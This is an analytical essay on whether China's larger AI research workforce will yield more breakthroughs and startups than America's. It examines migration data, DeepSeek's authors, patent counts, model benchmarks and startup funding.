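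The ten who went to China have had more influence than would be expected of such a small group. Two founded startups, two took senior posts at large technology companies, and five became professors at leading universities. One of the founders, Yang Zhilin, earned a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon and started Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models.

Return migration has grown in other sciences too. Stanford SCCEI's *China’s Scientific Rise Is Increasingly Fueled by Scientists Coming Home* (2026) counts 31 scientists returning to China in 2004 and 1,409 in 2022. More than half of the nearly 10,000 who returned over the whole period came from the United States.

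### Arrivals in America

The number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89% since 2017, according to Stanford HAI, and by 80% in the last year alone. These percentages imply that arrivals fell by about 45% over the first seven years. The sudden drop in the last year may be partly a recording delay, because Zeki, which supplied the data, may not notice that someone has moved until they publish or release something from their new address.

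Arrivals still slightly exceeded departures in 2025. Stanford HAI gives the net gain as 324.6 at its peak in 2022 and 26.0 in 2025. The chart plots 12-month averages, so these are most likely people per month, which would make the annual gain about 3,900 in 2022 and 310 in 2025. The 2025 gain is about 0.14% of the AI authors and inventors Zeki counts in the United States. Tech.co reports that Zeki's study calls this the "break even" point.

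Zeki's data leave out China, so they are a poor guide to movement between China and America. Fewer arrivals from India or Germany could account for much of the fall. The 89% figure is good evidence that America has become worse at attracting AI workers in general, but it doesn't measure how many of them China gained.

### Whether America is losing talent to China

In his 2025 report, Hook wrote that "the US is overwhelmingly losing talent to China", according to Future Campus. Carnegie's figures seem to show the reverse, with a net gain of 2,145 researchers for the United States in 2025 and a net loss of 1,729 for China.

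These figures are almost certainly cumulative, comparing the number of people who work in a country with the number who took their first degree there, although Carnegie's wording suggests a year's arrivals minus departures. Someone who left Nanjing in 1998 therefore counts toward China's loss the same as someone who left last year. The United States employs 34.2% of the group, according to The Information, but educated only 13%. With the sample size of 10,280 given by 凤凰网, that is a surplus of about 2,180 people. China employs 40.6% and educated 57%, a deficit of about 1,690. Both results match the published figures to within rounding.

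The same is true of Carnegie's ratio of 30 to one, down from 46 to one in 2022. It compares Chinese-origin researchers working in America with American-origin researchers working in China, regardless of when they moved. If 35% to 42% of the sampled researchers in America have Chinese first degrees, the American-origin group in China has only 40 to 50 people, so a few dozen moves could change the ratio a lot. Some of that group are probably Chinese citizens who went to college in America and returned home.

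A cumulative balance can stay heavily in America's favour even when recent changes favour China. The table applies Carnegie's percentages to all NeurIPS authors, assuming that papers had as many authors in 2022 as in 2025.

| Authors with a first degree from China | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Working in China | about 3,100 | about 10,100 |
| Working elsewhere | about 2,300 | about 4,500 |
| Share working in China | 57% | 69% |

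The number of Chinese-origin authors working outside China nearly doubled, so China's accumulated loss grew. But the number working in China more than tripled, accounting for about three-quarters of the total increase. Because the conference grew, these changes could have happened without anyone leaving America.

Hook's sentence is wrong about the accumulated balance, at least for top researchers, but closer to the truth about the recent trend. Even then, "losing" suggests that people are leaving, and only ten of Sheehan and Zhuang's 100 researchers went to China in six years. America has lost ground mostly by gaining a smaller share of new researchers.

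Hook may have used a different measure, counting moves between countries among all active AI researchers from their affiliations in Dimensions. That method would tend to exaggerate American losses. If a man finishes college in Xi'an, publishes his first paper during a doctorate in Michigan and then takes a job in Shanghai, the database would record his move to China but not his earlier move to America, because he had published nothing before it. Future Campus gives no numbers with the quotation, so it is unclear how much this affects Hook's conclusion.

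### Where DeepSeek's authors came from

DeepSeek has become the standard example of a Chinese company that doesn't depend on foreign training. *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI’s Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (Zegart and Johnston, 2025) used OpenAlex to trace the affiliations of people credited on the company's first five papers. Of the 201 with known affiliations, 111 had been only at Chinese institutions. Another 49 had been at an American institution at some point, 31 of them for just one year.

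A June 2026 update from the Hoover Institution added two papers, bringing the number of authors to 356. Of the 271 with known affiliations, 145 (53.5%) had only ever been affiliated with Chinese institutions, slightly less than the 55.2% of the year before. The share was lower among the 31 people who contributed to all seven papers, ten of whom had never been affiliated abroad.

The other 85 authors have no known affiliations. The share would be 65% if all of them had spent their careers in China and 41% if none had. The true share is probably closer to 65%, because people without a publication record are likely to be recent graduates or staff in non-research jobs.

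Errors in OpenAlex probably make the team look more international than it is. In the 2025 study, some DeepSeek authors have current affiliations with Boston Children's Hospital, the University of North Texas and the drug company Otsuka, which are unlikely employers for people who had just helped build a Chinese language model. The study also lists Wenfeng Liang, the name of DeepSeek's founder, among those who moved repeatedly between China and America, although published accounts place his education and career in China. OpenAlex most likely merged different people who share a name. The data can also understate time abroad, because someone who took a master's degree in London without publishing anything there would appear never to have left China.

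Hoover's figures on people who return need even more care, because the study began with the author lists of a company in China. Most of the people it found were therefore in China, and a former classmate who stayed in California and joined Google could not appear in it. Among authors who had moved between countries, 70.3% ended up in China, and Hoover concludes that American institutions train researchers who then leave. Sheehan and Zhuang began with people in America and found that only a tenth had gone to China.

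The DeepSeek data are much better evidence for Hoover's other conclusion, that China can now produce frontier researchers without American help. Over half of this leading laboratory's authors have no recorded experience abroad, though data from one company can't show how common this is.

### Why researchers stay or move

Better jobs are probably the main reason to stay in China. Sheehan and Zhuang note that five or ten years ago the country offered few chances to work at the forefront of AI. A graduate can now do so without moving across the world or working in a second language. According to The News International, Damien Ma of Carnegie China points to companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot, and to what they pay. Stan reports that Chinese AI and chip companies are giving engineers shares to keep them. City AM lists competitive salaries, research funding and government-backed incentives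 as reasons for people abroad to return.

The United States has also become less welcoming. From 2018, actual and proposed limits on student visas left many Chinese researchers unsure whether they could finish their degrees, and visa renewals were slow. Prosecutors brought high-profile cases against Chinese researchers, many of which collapsed. In a 2021 survey cited by Sheehan and Zhuang, 42% of university researchers who identified as Chinese said they felt racially profiled by the American government. Times Higher Education's *‘Very difficult moment’ prompts flight of US scientists to China* describes a bill in Congress that would all but bar researchers with any ties to China from federal research funding.

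Some people who stay in China may not be free to leave. The Decoder reports, citing insiders, that a few prominent DeepSeek employees have had to surrender their passports. Nothing suggests that this is common enough to affect the national figures.

The share of Chinese-origin authors working in China rose by about 20 percentage points between 2019 and 2022, before DeepSeek existed, and by 12 points in the next three years, so the recent boom in Chinese AI companies can't explain most of the increase. Pandemic travel restrictions and American visa limits may have contributed to the earlier rise, but many of the 2022 authors had chosen a graduate school before 2020. The growing quality of Chinese universities was probably more important for them.

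The same delay applies to newer policies. A doctoral student with a paper at NeurIPS in 2025 typically chose a university between 2020 and 2023. America's proposed fee for H-1B visas could soon send some new graduates home, but students it now deters from applying to American doctoral programmes would mostly begin to publish in 2028 or later.

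## Whether more researchers bring more breakthroughs

The Economist spends only two sentences arguing that the size of a workforce matters. It concedes that not all of China's science and engineering graduates will produce frontier innovations, but says a large pool of researchers "increases the chance of breakthroughs" and makes new technologies spread faster. Hook's 2025 report, as quoted by Future Campus, is more sweeping. It says that given China's research output, influence and production of talent, "the direction of travel appears inexorable."

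Neither source estimates how much difference extra researchers make. That depends on how often researchers duplicate each other's work, how good they are, and what they have to work with.

### From head counts to discoveries

In the simplest model, every researcher has the same small chance of making a breakthrough in a given year. If the chance is one in 10,000, a country with 10,000 researchers can expect one breakthrough a year, and a country with 30,000 can expect three. The chance of getting at least one rises more slowly, from 63% to 95%, because it can't go above 100%.

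This model assumes that researchers never duplicate each other's discoveries. The economist Charles Jones dropped that assumption in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth* (1995), which introduced a widely used idea-production function:

new ideas per year = δ × L^λ × A^φ

L is the number of researchers, A is the stock of existing ideas, and δ is a constant. The exponent λ reflects how much researchers duplicate each other's work. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers produce twice as many ideas. If it is lower, they produce less than twice as many, because some of them are pursuing the same ideas. If λ is 0.75, doubling the number of researchers raises output by about 68%, since 2^0.75 is about 1.68, and tripling it raises output by about 128%.

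The exponent φ measures whether past discoveries make new ones easier or harder. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) found that doubling the density of computer chips every two years took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. If AI is similar, a growing workforce may only keep progress steady. But that would affect every country, so it has little bearing on which one leads.

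Duplication may not reduce China's advantage over America at all. If researchers everywhere read the same papers, pursue the same discoveries and are equally likely to make them first, some effort is wasted, but a country with three times as many researchers still makes three times as many of the discoveries. The advantage would shrink to 2.28 times only if each country worked in isolation. AI is somewhere in between, because many laboratories publish their methods and others keep them secret.

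Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, contrasts three leading American companies with a changing group of dozens of Chinese ones. If the Chinese companies train similar language models, much of their work must overlap. But they also try more separate approaches, and when one company falls behind, another can take its place.

The assumption that every researcher has the same chance of making a breakthrough is harder to defend. DeepSeek's seven best-known papers had 356 authors, about 1% of the active AI researchers Hook counted in China. A large pool can still help, because it lets a company be more selective. Hiring the best 300 people means taking the top 1% of a pool of 30,000, but the top 3% of a pool of 10,000. If ability followed a bell curve, the weakest person hired would be 2.3 standard deviations above average in the first case and 1.9 in the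 second. That gain is modest, but it would be larger if a few people were far better than everyone else. American companies also draw on a pool much larger than their own country's, since about two-thirds of the top researchers in America took their first degree abroad.

### Citations, prizes and original work

China received 20.6% of citations to AI papers in 2024 and the United States 12.6%, according to *China has 'nearly erased' America's lead in AI*, Rogelberg's (2026) Fortune article about Stanford HAI's AI Index. China therefore leads by about 1.6 to one in citations, compared with three to one in Hook's head counts, so the United States gets nearly twice as many citations per active researcher. Duplication alone would explain this only if the exponent on the number of researchers were about 0.45. More likely, the two countries differ in several ways, including the share of researchers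 who are still students.

Breakthroughs are rare, so average citation rates are a poor guide to them. The 100 most-cited AI papers of each year are a better guide. Stanford HAI reports that the number of these from China grew from 33 in 2021 to 41 in 2024, though some of the 41 probably have American co-authors as well. China produced about 29% of all AI papers with a known country in Stanford HAI's data, so its share of the most-cited papers is higher than its share of papers overall.

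A paper can also collect citations because it describes something useful. Anyone who builds on a freely available model is likely to cite the report that introduced it, and Chinese companies release many such models. The median citation count of DeepSeek's authors rose from 249 to 681 between the Hoover Institution's two studies. In *DeepSeek AI and the Great Talent Competition*, Johnston and Zegart attribute the rise partly to how quickly the field took up the company's 2025 work.

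Asialink's *Why China can't win the AI-led industrial revolution* observes that major international AI awards have very rarely, if ever, gone to researchers for breakthroughs made at Chinese institutions. But the most prestigious awards often honour work that is decades old, so they are poor evidence about a workforce that has grown so recently.

*We Trained China's AI Researchers*, a student opinion piece in the Stanford Review, argues that Chinese researchers used to adapt American ideas and now produce their own. One of its examples is a new way of generating images, which won a NeurIPS 2024 best paper award for a team that included researchers from ByteDance, TikTok's owner. The article also mentions ResNet, a 2016 design for image recognition that became one of the foundations of modern AI. Microsoft's Beijing laboratory developed it when China had far fewer AI researchers than it has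 now.

In China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), Tang Jie, a computer scientist at Tsinghua, said China still needs more breakthroughs of its own, rather than improvements on existing approaches. Yu Xiaohui, a former head of a government research academy, said the country lags behind the frontier in original innovation. China Daily is a state newspaper with little reason to exaggerate such weaknesses.

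### Notable models

Stanford HAI also counts notable AI models, using a list from the research group Epoch AI. Epoch selects models that advanced the state of the art, have historical significance or are highly cited. The table compares the 2025 results with Hook's totals.

| | Active AI researchers (Hook, 2025) | Notable models, 2025 | Models per 1,000 researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 30,000 | 30 | 1 |
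| United States | 10,000 | 50 | 5 |
| European Union | 20,000 | 1 | 0.05 |

Duplication can't explain this, because it can only reduce the advantage of a larger workforce, not reverse it, as long as extra researchers add anything at all. The EU is an even clearer example than China. It has twice as many active AI researchers as America but produced only one notable model, from France.

Hook's totals leave out company staff who don't publish, which partly explains the gap between America's rate and China's. Companies produced 87 of the 95 notable models in 2025, and universities produced one on their own. OpenAI, Google and Alibaba together produced 42. But America would need 50,000 researchers, five times Hook's figure, to bring its rate down to China's. Staff who don't publish could account for some of that difference, but probably not all.

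The list is also selective, and a model counts for every country where an author's institution is based. Neither problem seems large enough to reverse the ranking.

### The gap between the best models

A count of models gives a minor model the same weight as the best in the world. Comparisons of the best American and Chinese models show a much smaller gap, and most of the recent ones show China catching up.

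The most widely quoted figure is 2.7%, from the AI Index. Rogelberg explains that this was the lead Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had over ByteDance's Dola-Seed 2.0 in March 2026 on Arena, a site where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The percentage means little because Arena's scale has no natural zero. The lead was 39 points, which under the usual formula for such ratings means people would prefer the American model about 56% of the time.

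Analysts at Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 9% in May and 6% in June, down from an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). The June figure followed strong results from GLM-5.2, a model made by the Beijing company Zhipu AI (Z.ai). By early October the gap was about 3%, China Daily reports, after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September.

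The American lead looks larger when it is estimated in months. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and found it about eight months behind the frontier. DeepSeek itself estimated three to six months, according to CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*. In late November, Ahmed (2026) wrote in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the gap could be up to nine months. Ahmed blames export controls, Chinese chip systems that are still maturing, and a crackdown on distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one.

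A gap of 3% and a gap of several months can both be correct. If the leading scores rise by half a percent a month, a model that is 3% behind needs six months to reach today's best score. The size of the gap also depends on the tests used. *How far behind are open models?* compares open models, which anyone can download, with closed ones on 17 benchmarks. The open models were four to six months behind on public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on private ones. Developers can train for a test they can see, so the private results are probably the better guide to general ability.

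Epoch AI (2026) estimates that open models have trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. The estimate doesn't compare China with America directly, but Chinese companies make many of the strongest open models. CAISI (2026) judged that Zhipu's GLM-5.2 was probably the best open model in the world when it was released, though still behind the best American models.

Results also vary by task. Moonshot published results on 35 benchmarks for its Kimi K3 model in July, and Kimi beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12 of them, according to scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026). *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi performed well below the leading models on cybersecurity tests run by the British and American governments.

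So China's best models are probably between a few months and nine months behind America's, although China has about three times as many active AI researchers. China's research workforce may well have supplied the people who narrowed the gap, but it took more than a decade to build, and the gap narrowed too suddenly for the workforce's growth to be the whole explanation. Zhang Yaqin, who founded an AI institute at Tsinghua, told China Daily that China was two to three years behind before DeepSeek's breakthrough and two to three months behind after it.

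### Chips and computing power

The strongest rival explanation for America's lead is computing power. AI companies need large numbers of advanced chips to run preliminary experiments and train models, and American export controls limit which chips China can buy. Stanford HAI counts 5,427 data centres in the United States, more than ten times as many as in any other country. Data centres vary a lot in size, so this is a crude measure of capacity. American models also use more computing power in training, although recent figures are estimates because the leading companies no longer disclose them.

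An advantage in computing power could outweigh a lead in researchers. Suppose, for illustration, that research output is proportional to the square root of the number of researchers multiplied by the square root of computing power. A country with three times as many researchers as its rival but a tenth of the computing power would produce 55% as much research. It would need a third of its rival's computing power to match its rival's output.

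A shortage of good chips also takes up researchers' time. Yu told China Daily that Chinese chips often use different software systems, so developers spend longer adapting their models to each one. Some of China's extra researchers are presumably doing work that nobody at an American company needs to do.

Some evidence counts against this explanation. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who follows open models closely, wrote in Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) that he was surprised the top closed models hadn't pulled further ahead of open ones, given how much more computing power their makers have. If computing power were all that mattered, the gap should have grown.

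One possible reason is that skilled people can make up for a lack of chips. In CSET's *DeepSeek's Release of an Open-Weight Frontier AI Model*, John Bansemer and Kyle Miller argue that export controls pushed DeepSeek to use memory more efficiently and to train on AI-generated data. The Hoover Institution also treats DeepSeek as an early warning that people matter as well as hardware.

Another possible reason is that following takes less work than leading. A company that knows a method works can skip the failed experiments that came before it, and it can use distillation to train its own model on the outputs of a rival's. Catching up takes able engineers, but it doesn't require breakthroughs. A narrow gap is therefore better evidence that China has enough good researchers to keep up than that having more of them leads to more discoveries.

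Better access to chips would help show which of these explanations is right. If China's models took the lead soon after its companies obtained as much computing power as their American rivals, a shortage of chips had probably been holding back a stronger workforce. If the models stayed a few months behind, the problem would more likely be in the research itself.

AI systems now do part of AI research, which could make computing power matter even more and head counts less. American companies use their models to speed up work on the next ones, and CFR suggests that this may be widening their lead. It cites Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which Anthropic and OpenAI announced in April 2026 and which both improved greatly on their predecessors. In the idea-production function, such systems count as additional researchers, but a country adds them by running more chips, not by training more graduates.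 Suppose America had 10,000 human researchers and China had 30,000, and AI did the work of another 40,000 in America and 10,000 in China. America would then have the equivalent of 50,000 researchers and China 40,000. Chinese companies can also use AI this way, and people may still have to decide which experiments are worth running, so a large workforce would still have some value. But a count of published authors becomes a weaker predictor of breakthroughs as AI does more of the research.

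### Whether technology spreads faster

The Economist's other claim, that a large pool of researchers helps new technologies spread, has some direct support. *Four Facts About U.S.-China AI Competition in Science* (Trišović, Fogelson and Thompson, 2026) used language models to find scientific papers from 2012 to 2024 whose authors had actually used a foundation model, a large model adaptable to many tasks. China and the United States together accounted for about 53% of such uses over the last five years. Their totals for the period were similar, but China was well ahead in 2024. China also led in fine-tuning, or further training an existing model for a particular purpose, which often takes considerable expertise.

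American scientists used more powerful models, which by 2024 were on average 2.2 times as large as those in Chinese papers. Their work also had more impact, as measured by citations and journal prestige, even when the models were of similar size.

The number of uses is an imperfect measure of how fast a technology spreads, because it also depends on how much science a country publishes. If China published 20% more papers than America, and 20% more papers that used foundation models, the technology would have spread equally far in both countries. The share of each country's papers that use foundation models would be a fairer measure.

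Scientific papers also reveal little about the use of AI in factories, hospitals and offices. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding has long argued that widespread use matters more than invention for technologies with many applications. His *China's AI Implementation Gap* distinguishes a country's ability to make new advances from its ability to spread them through the economy. It finds China weak at spreading them, citing its limited adoption of earlier information technologies, regulatory obstacles and a shortage of skills.

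Ding's argument is a problem for The Economist's claim because it concerns people other than researchers. A hospital that wants to use AI to read scans needs staff who can install the system, connect it to patient records and notice when it fails. Most of them will never publish a paper on AI, so Digital Science doesn't count them. China could have the largest number of active AI researchers in the world and still have too few such staff.

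The Chinese government is trying to close that gap. Its "AI Plus" plan prioritizes adoption over building human-level AI and aims for AI agents to reach 70% penetration by 2027 and over 90% by 2030, according to Digital Watch's *China's AI+ Economy*. Officials could meet these targets with fairly superficial use. China also installs nearly nine times as many industrial robots as the United States, according to Rogelberg, but that probably reflects how much it manufactures more than how many AI researchers it has.

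Open models spread across borders almost immediately. According to China Daily, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was the most-used model in the 30 days to early October on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models. A Stanford course on reinforcement learning allowed only Alibaba's models for final projects, according to a Stanford Review article by students who took it.

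## Whether more researchers bring more companies

Hook predicts in The Economist that the people now training in China will lead to a great many new companies there. For that to happen, enough of them have to stay in China, and some of those have to want to start a business, be free to do so, raise money and find customers. A shortfall at any of these steps can cancel the advantage of having more researchers. If a country has three times as many researchers as its rival, but each is a tenth as likely to start a company that investors will fund, it ends up with 30% as many funded companies.

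China does well on the first condition. Nearly 70% of NeurIPS authors who took their first degree in China now work there, City AM reports. The later steps are harder to measure, and Hook's own evidence on them is mixed.

### Hook's evidence on both sides

Hook's 2025 report finds that America leads in AI startups and is better at turning AI research into products. Future Campus says Hook attributes the country's success with products to links between its universities and industry. The report also cites China's strengths, including its patents and the 156 institutions with more than 50 AI papers each. Those institutions account for at least 7,800 papers, about a third of China's total in Dimensions.

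Ellis writes that this spread supports a nationwide "innovation ecosystem". That may be true of research, but American startups have done very well without such a spread. Companies in California received $218 billion of the $285.9 billion that private investors put into American AI companies in 2025, according to Stanford HAI. New companies need investors, experienced staff and early customers, and a single cluster may supply these better than 156 scattered research centres.

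Ellis also says China leads the United States tenfold on some measures of patents and company research. That looks too high for company research. Companies write a smaller share of AI papers in China than in the United States, and applying the shares in Stanford HAI's data to each country's total gives Chinese companies only about 1.8 times as many papers as American ones. The tenfold lead more likely comes from patents.

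### What the patent counts measure

A patent lets its owner stop others from using an invention, but only in the country that granted it. Three counts of AI patents put China well ahead of the United States, though by less than ten to one. One is from Stanford HAI, and another, by Hanming Fang and colleagues, appears in Stanford SCCEI's *China Leads the World in AI Patents*. The third is from the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a United Nations agency, and covers only generative AI, which produces content such as text and images. The Standard's *China leads US in GenAI patents* reports WIPO's figures.

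| Count | What it covers | China | United States | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford HAI | AI patents granted in 2024 | about 98,000 | about 15,900 | 6.2 |
| Fang and colleagues, in Stanford SCCEI | AI patents granted in 2023 | 183,302 | 48,197 | 3.8 |
| WIPO, in The Standard | Generative-AI inventions, 2014–2023 | over 38,000 | 6,276 | 6.1 |

The first two count granted patents, so most of the gap between them probably comes from their different methods of identifying AI patents. Fang and colleagues trained a language model on patents that people had labelled by hand. They found that the US patent office's own method identifies fewer than 40% of true AI patents, and that nearly 60% of the patents it flags are not about AI.

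A far more lopsided comparison puts AI patent applications in 2024 at 35,423 for China and 2,678 for five other countries combined. If the United States is one of the five, the second number is hard to accept, because Stanford HAI counts nearly six times that many American AI patents granted that year, and applications normally outnumber grants. A narrow definition of AI could explain part of the discrepancy, and publication delays could explain more. Patent offices generally publish an application 18 months after filing, so a count made in 2025 would miss many American applications from 2024. It could miss fewer Chinese ones, because applicants in China can ask for earlier publication.

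Patent application counts also include applications that are later rejected. If China's office rejected half of its AI applications and America's rejected a quarter, a nine-to-one lead in applications would become a six-to-one lead in patents. Counting grants solves that problem, but it doesn't show whether the two offices are equally strict.

Filing abroad is a tougher test, since a foreign patent office has to approve the invention too. Fewer than 10% of China's generative-AI applications are filed internationally, according to MUFG, citing IFI Claims, which belongs to Digital Science. Owners who file only in China have no right to stop a competitor in America or Germany from using their inventions. At that rate, fewer than 3,800 of the 38,000 Chinese inventions WIPO counted would have protection abroad. That is below the American total of 6,276, although many American inventions are presumably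 protected only at home too.

The Chinese companies that do file for patents abroad are often large and well established. China Innovation Watch reports that Chinese companies filed 20,081 applications with the European Patent Office in 2024, across all fields of technology. Huawei filed more than a fifth of them, and the other leading applicants included the battery maker CATL and the phone maker Xiaomi.

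### Subsidies and university patents

Sceptics argue that subsidies and official targets lead Chinese organisations to patent things of little value. Fang and colleagues tested this by measuring how much a company's share price rose on the day it received a patent, after allowing for movements in the wider market. In both countries, AI patents raised share prices more than other patents did. This is good evidence that investors value AI patents, but it only compares them with other patents from the same country. If subsidies had lowered the value of all Chinese patents equally, AI patents could still have raised share prices more than the rest.

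Josh Lerner of Harvard Business School and his co-authors looked instead at the text of nearly 14 million Chinese patents, concentrating on 14 technologies that the Pentagon considers critical (as described in Osmonbekov, 2026, *Forget DeepSeek. China’s real ‘Sputnik moment’ is happening on campus*). They found no sign that quality fell as the number of patents rose. In the early 1990s, under 2% of Chinese patents in these fields contained "disruptive" technical language. By 2022, 16% did, compared with roughly 20% of American ones.

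The sceptics' simplest claim, that China's patents are mostly worthless, therefore looks wrong. University ownership is a bigger problem for Hook's prediction. Universities account for more than a quarter of Chinese inventions in the critical technologies, compared with 3.3% in the United States, and Dan Wang, an analyst at the consultancy Eurasia Group, told Osmonbekov that few Chinese university patents reach the market. An unlicensed patent held by a university such as Zhejiang adds to China's total without creating a company.

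An AI company may hardly use patents. China Innovation Watch describes one Chinese company with four granted patents and ten pending applications in China, and says its defensive approach is similar to OpenAI's.

### New companies and the money behind them

Startup counts are much closer to what Hook predicted. Stanford HAI uses data from Quid, which tracks private funding of AI companies that have raised more than $1.5 million since 2013. The 2024 figures below are from the previous year's AI Index, as reprinted by MUFG.

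| | Newly funded AI companies, 2024 | Newly funded AI companies, 2025 | Total, 2013–2025 | Private AI investment, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1,073 | 1,953 | 8,909 | $285.9 billion |
| Britain | 116 | 172 | 1,057 | $5.9 billion |
| China | 98 | 161 | 1,766 | $12.4 billion |

America's lead over China in newly funded companies has widened, contrary to Hook's 2025 claim that China's startup scene was catching up fast. Between 2013 and 2023, America had about four such companies for every Chinese one, a ratio calculated by subtracting the last two years from the totals. The ratio rose to 11 in 2024 and 12 in 2025. China averaged about 137 newly funded companies a year from 2013 to 2023 but had fewer in 2024, even though its supply of AI researchers had grown enormously.

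By Hook's totals, China had about five newly funded AI companies in 2025 for every 1,000 active AI researchers, and the United States had 195. At its current rate, China would need about 364,000 researchers to match the American number of companies. The number of researchers is therefore a poor guide to the number of startups. These figures don't measure how often researchers become founders, because many people who start AI companies have never published a paper.

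Like America, Europe had more newly funded AI companies than China in 2025. Its total, including Britain, was 639, four times China's, although Hook's totals show fewer researchers in the EU than in China.

Quid's data leave out a good deal of Chinese money. State-backed "guidance funds", which invest for profit and to further government priorities, put an estimated $184 billion into AI companies between 2000 and 2023. If they invested all of that in the last ten of those years, they averaged about $18 billion a year. Adding that to China's private investment in 2025 gives about $31 billion, still a ninth of the American figure. China announced another state venture fund in March 2025, worth $138 billion, but it covers other advanced technologies as well as AI.

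The dollar totals also exaggerate how much easier it is for an ordinary American startup to raise money. OpenAI's $40 billion round was more than three times all private AI investment in China that year. Such deals have less effect on the number of funded companies, and Quid would have to be missing about 1,800 Chinese companies a year for China to match the American number. It probably misses some, especially those that fund themselves or rely on a parent company. It could easily have missed DeepSeek, for example, whose founder started it with money from his hedge fund.

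### Listings, sales and customers

Two Chinese developers of large language models, Zhipu and MiniMax, listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. Rogelberg reports that 40 listings there raised $110 billion in the first quarter, a five-year high. The amount is probably in Hong Kong dollars, which would be about US$14 billion, and presumably covers companies in every industry.

Zhipu's revenue in the first half of 2026 was 954 million yuan (about $142 million), five times as much as a year earlier, according to *透视大模型双雄中报* (2026), an article in the Beijing business newspaper 北京商报. MiniMax's revenue nearly quadrupled to $117 million. Both companies used to depend on other products but now earn most of their revenue by charging developers and businesses to use their models online.

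American companies are far larger. Stanford HAI puts annualised revenue, which projects recent sales over a full year, at $25 billion for OpenAI and $19 billion for Anthropic in early 2026. Doubling the first-half revenue of Zhipu and MiniMax gives a combined total of a little over $500 million. The two American companies were earning about 85 times as much, at a slightly earlier date. MiniMax has grown quickly since, and says its annual recurring revenue passed $800 million in August, which would still be only about a thirtieth of OpenAI's early 2026 figure.

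Listed startups are only part of China's AI industry. Wang Chao, the founder of a Chinese think tank, told Beijing Business Today that their revenue is not among the industry's highest and can't represent the industry as a whole. Alibaba and ByteDance also sell AI, as part of much larger businesses. If they succeed, they could employ many of China's graduates without adding to the number of new companies, which would support a looser version of Hook's prediction than the one he made.

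Both listed companies lose money. Yicai Global's *MiniMax's Shares Rise After Chinese AI Firm Narrows Loss* (2026) reports that MiniMax had a net loss of $358 million, 11% smaller than a year earlier. Excluding share-based pay, listing costs and changes in the value of certain financial liabilities, the loss more than doubled to $293 million, according to 卜's *MiniMax上半年收入同比暴增283%*. The adjusted figure is a better guide to the business. On that measure, MiniMax lost about $2.50 for each dollar of revenue, down from roughly $4.60, while Zhipu lost about two yuan for each yuan of revenue, down from nine.

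Whether Chinese AI companies can become profitable depends partly on where they find customers. Fortune (2026) says that Chinese companies look abroad for revenue because the pool of profits is smaller and capital is tighter in China than in America. MiniMax earned 60.8% of its revenue outside mainland China in the first half of 2026. But the mainland's share rose from 28% a year earlier to 39%, so domestic demand may be less of an obstacle than it was.

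These listings could also help the next generation of startups. Early investors who sell their shares can put the money into younger companies, and the prospect of a listing makes it easier to attract investors. *MiniMax与智谱上半年财报对比* (2026), on the Chinese business site 虎嗅网, reports that restrictions on selling about 40% of Zhipu's original shares, and on selling MiniMax's core insider holdings, end in January 2027. When some of MiniMax's restrictions ended in July, its shares fell by 18% in a day. Early investors who want to sell a lot of stock may therefore receive much less than today's prices suggest.

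### Who founded the leading companies

Liang Wenfeng, who studied at Zhejiang University in Hangzhou, founded DeepSeek in 2023. He had left university more than ten years earlier and had already built a successful hedge fund, so he was not a new graduate turning research into a business. Stanford FSI's *Taking Stock of the DeepSeek Shock* describes his staff as new graduates in a flat organisation, where their own interests shaped much of their work.

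Yang Zhilin of Moonshot AI took his first degree in China, earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon, and then returned to China. A count of AI students in China during his doctorate would have missed him.

Zhipu grew out of research laboratories at Tsinghua University, according to China Innovation Watch. One of its founders, Tang Jie, is a Tsinghua computer scientist who also earned his doctorate there. Of the three companies, Zhipu fits Hook's account best, because a Chinese university supplied both a founder and the research. Tsinghua also funds AI startups through its own investment companies, but few of the 156 institutions in Hook's report are likely to have comparable wealth or connections.

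Brookings cites DeepSeek and Manus, a Chinese-founded maker of AI agents, as companies whose founders and core technical teams trained largely in China. Manus moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025. Its founders' education supports Hook's view of Chinese universities, but the move shows that a company can start in China and later leave.

All of these companies are famous because they succeeded. They show that people trained in China can start important AI companies, but they don't show how many of the students in Digital Science's count will try to start one.

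### Whether graduates are what China lacks

More graduates would lead to many more companies only if a shortage of trained people were holding China back. In recent years, the number of newly funded companies fell while the workforce grew, which suggests that money was the bigger constraint. Brookings reports that urban youth unemployment exceeded 20% in 2023, which analysts link to a mismatch between graduates' skills and the jobs available. But that figure covers all urban young people, and the best AI graduates are in strong demand.

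A larger workforce can still help startups indirectly. Companies can hire more easily when there are more engineers, and they can use what universities discover. Stanford SCCEI offers some evidence that they do use public research. When private Chinese companies cite earlier AI patents, they are more likely to cite those of universities and state-owned companies (0.533) than those of other private companies (0.467). The two numbers add up to one, so they could be simple shares of citations, which would depend on how many patents each group owns. If the numbers are already adjusted for that, they suggest that publicly funded research is useful to business.

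A direct test could compare Chinese cities, because their universities started AI degree programmes at different times and business registers record when and where companies began. If cities with early programmes later gained more AI companies than similar cities that started late, the graduates probably contributed. Researchers would have to account for universities' tendency to add AI courses where the industry is already growing. They would also need to track where graduates moved, since someone who studied in Chengdu may start a company in Shenzhen.

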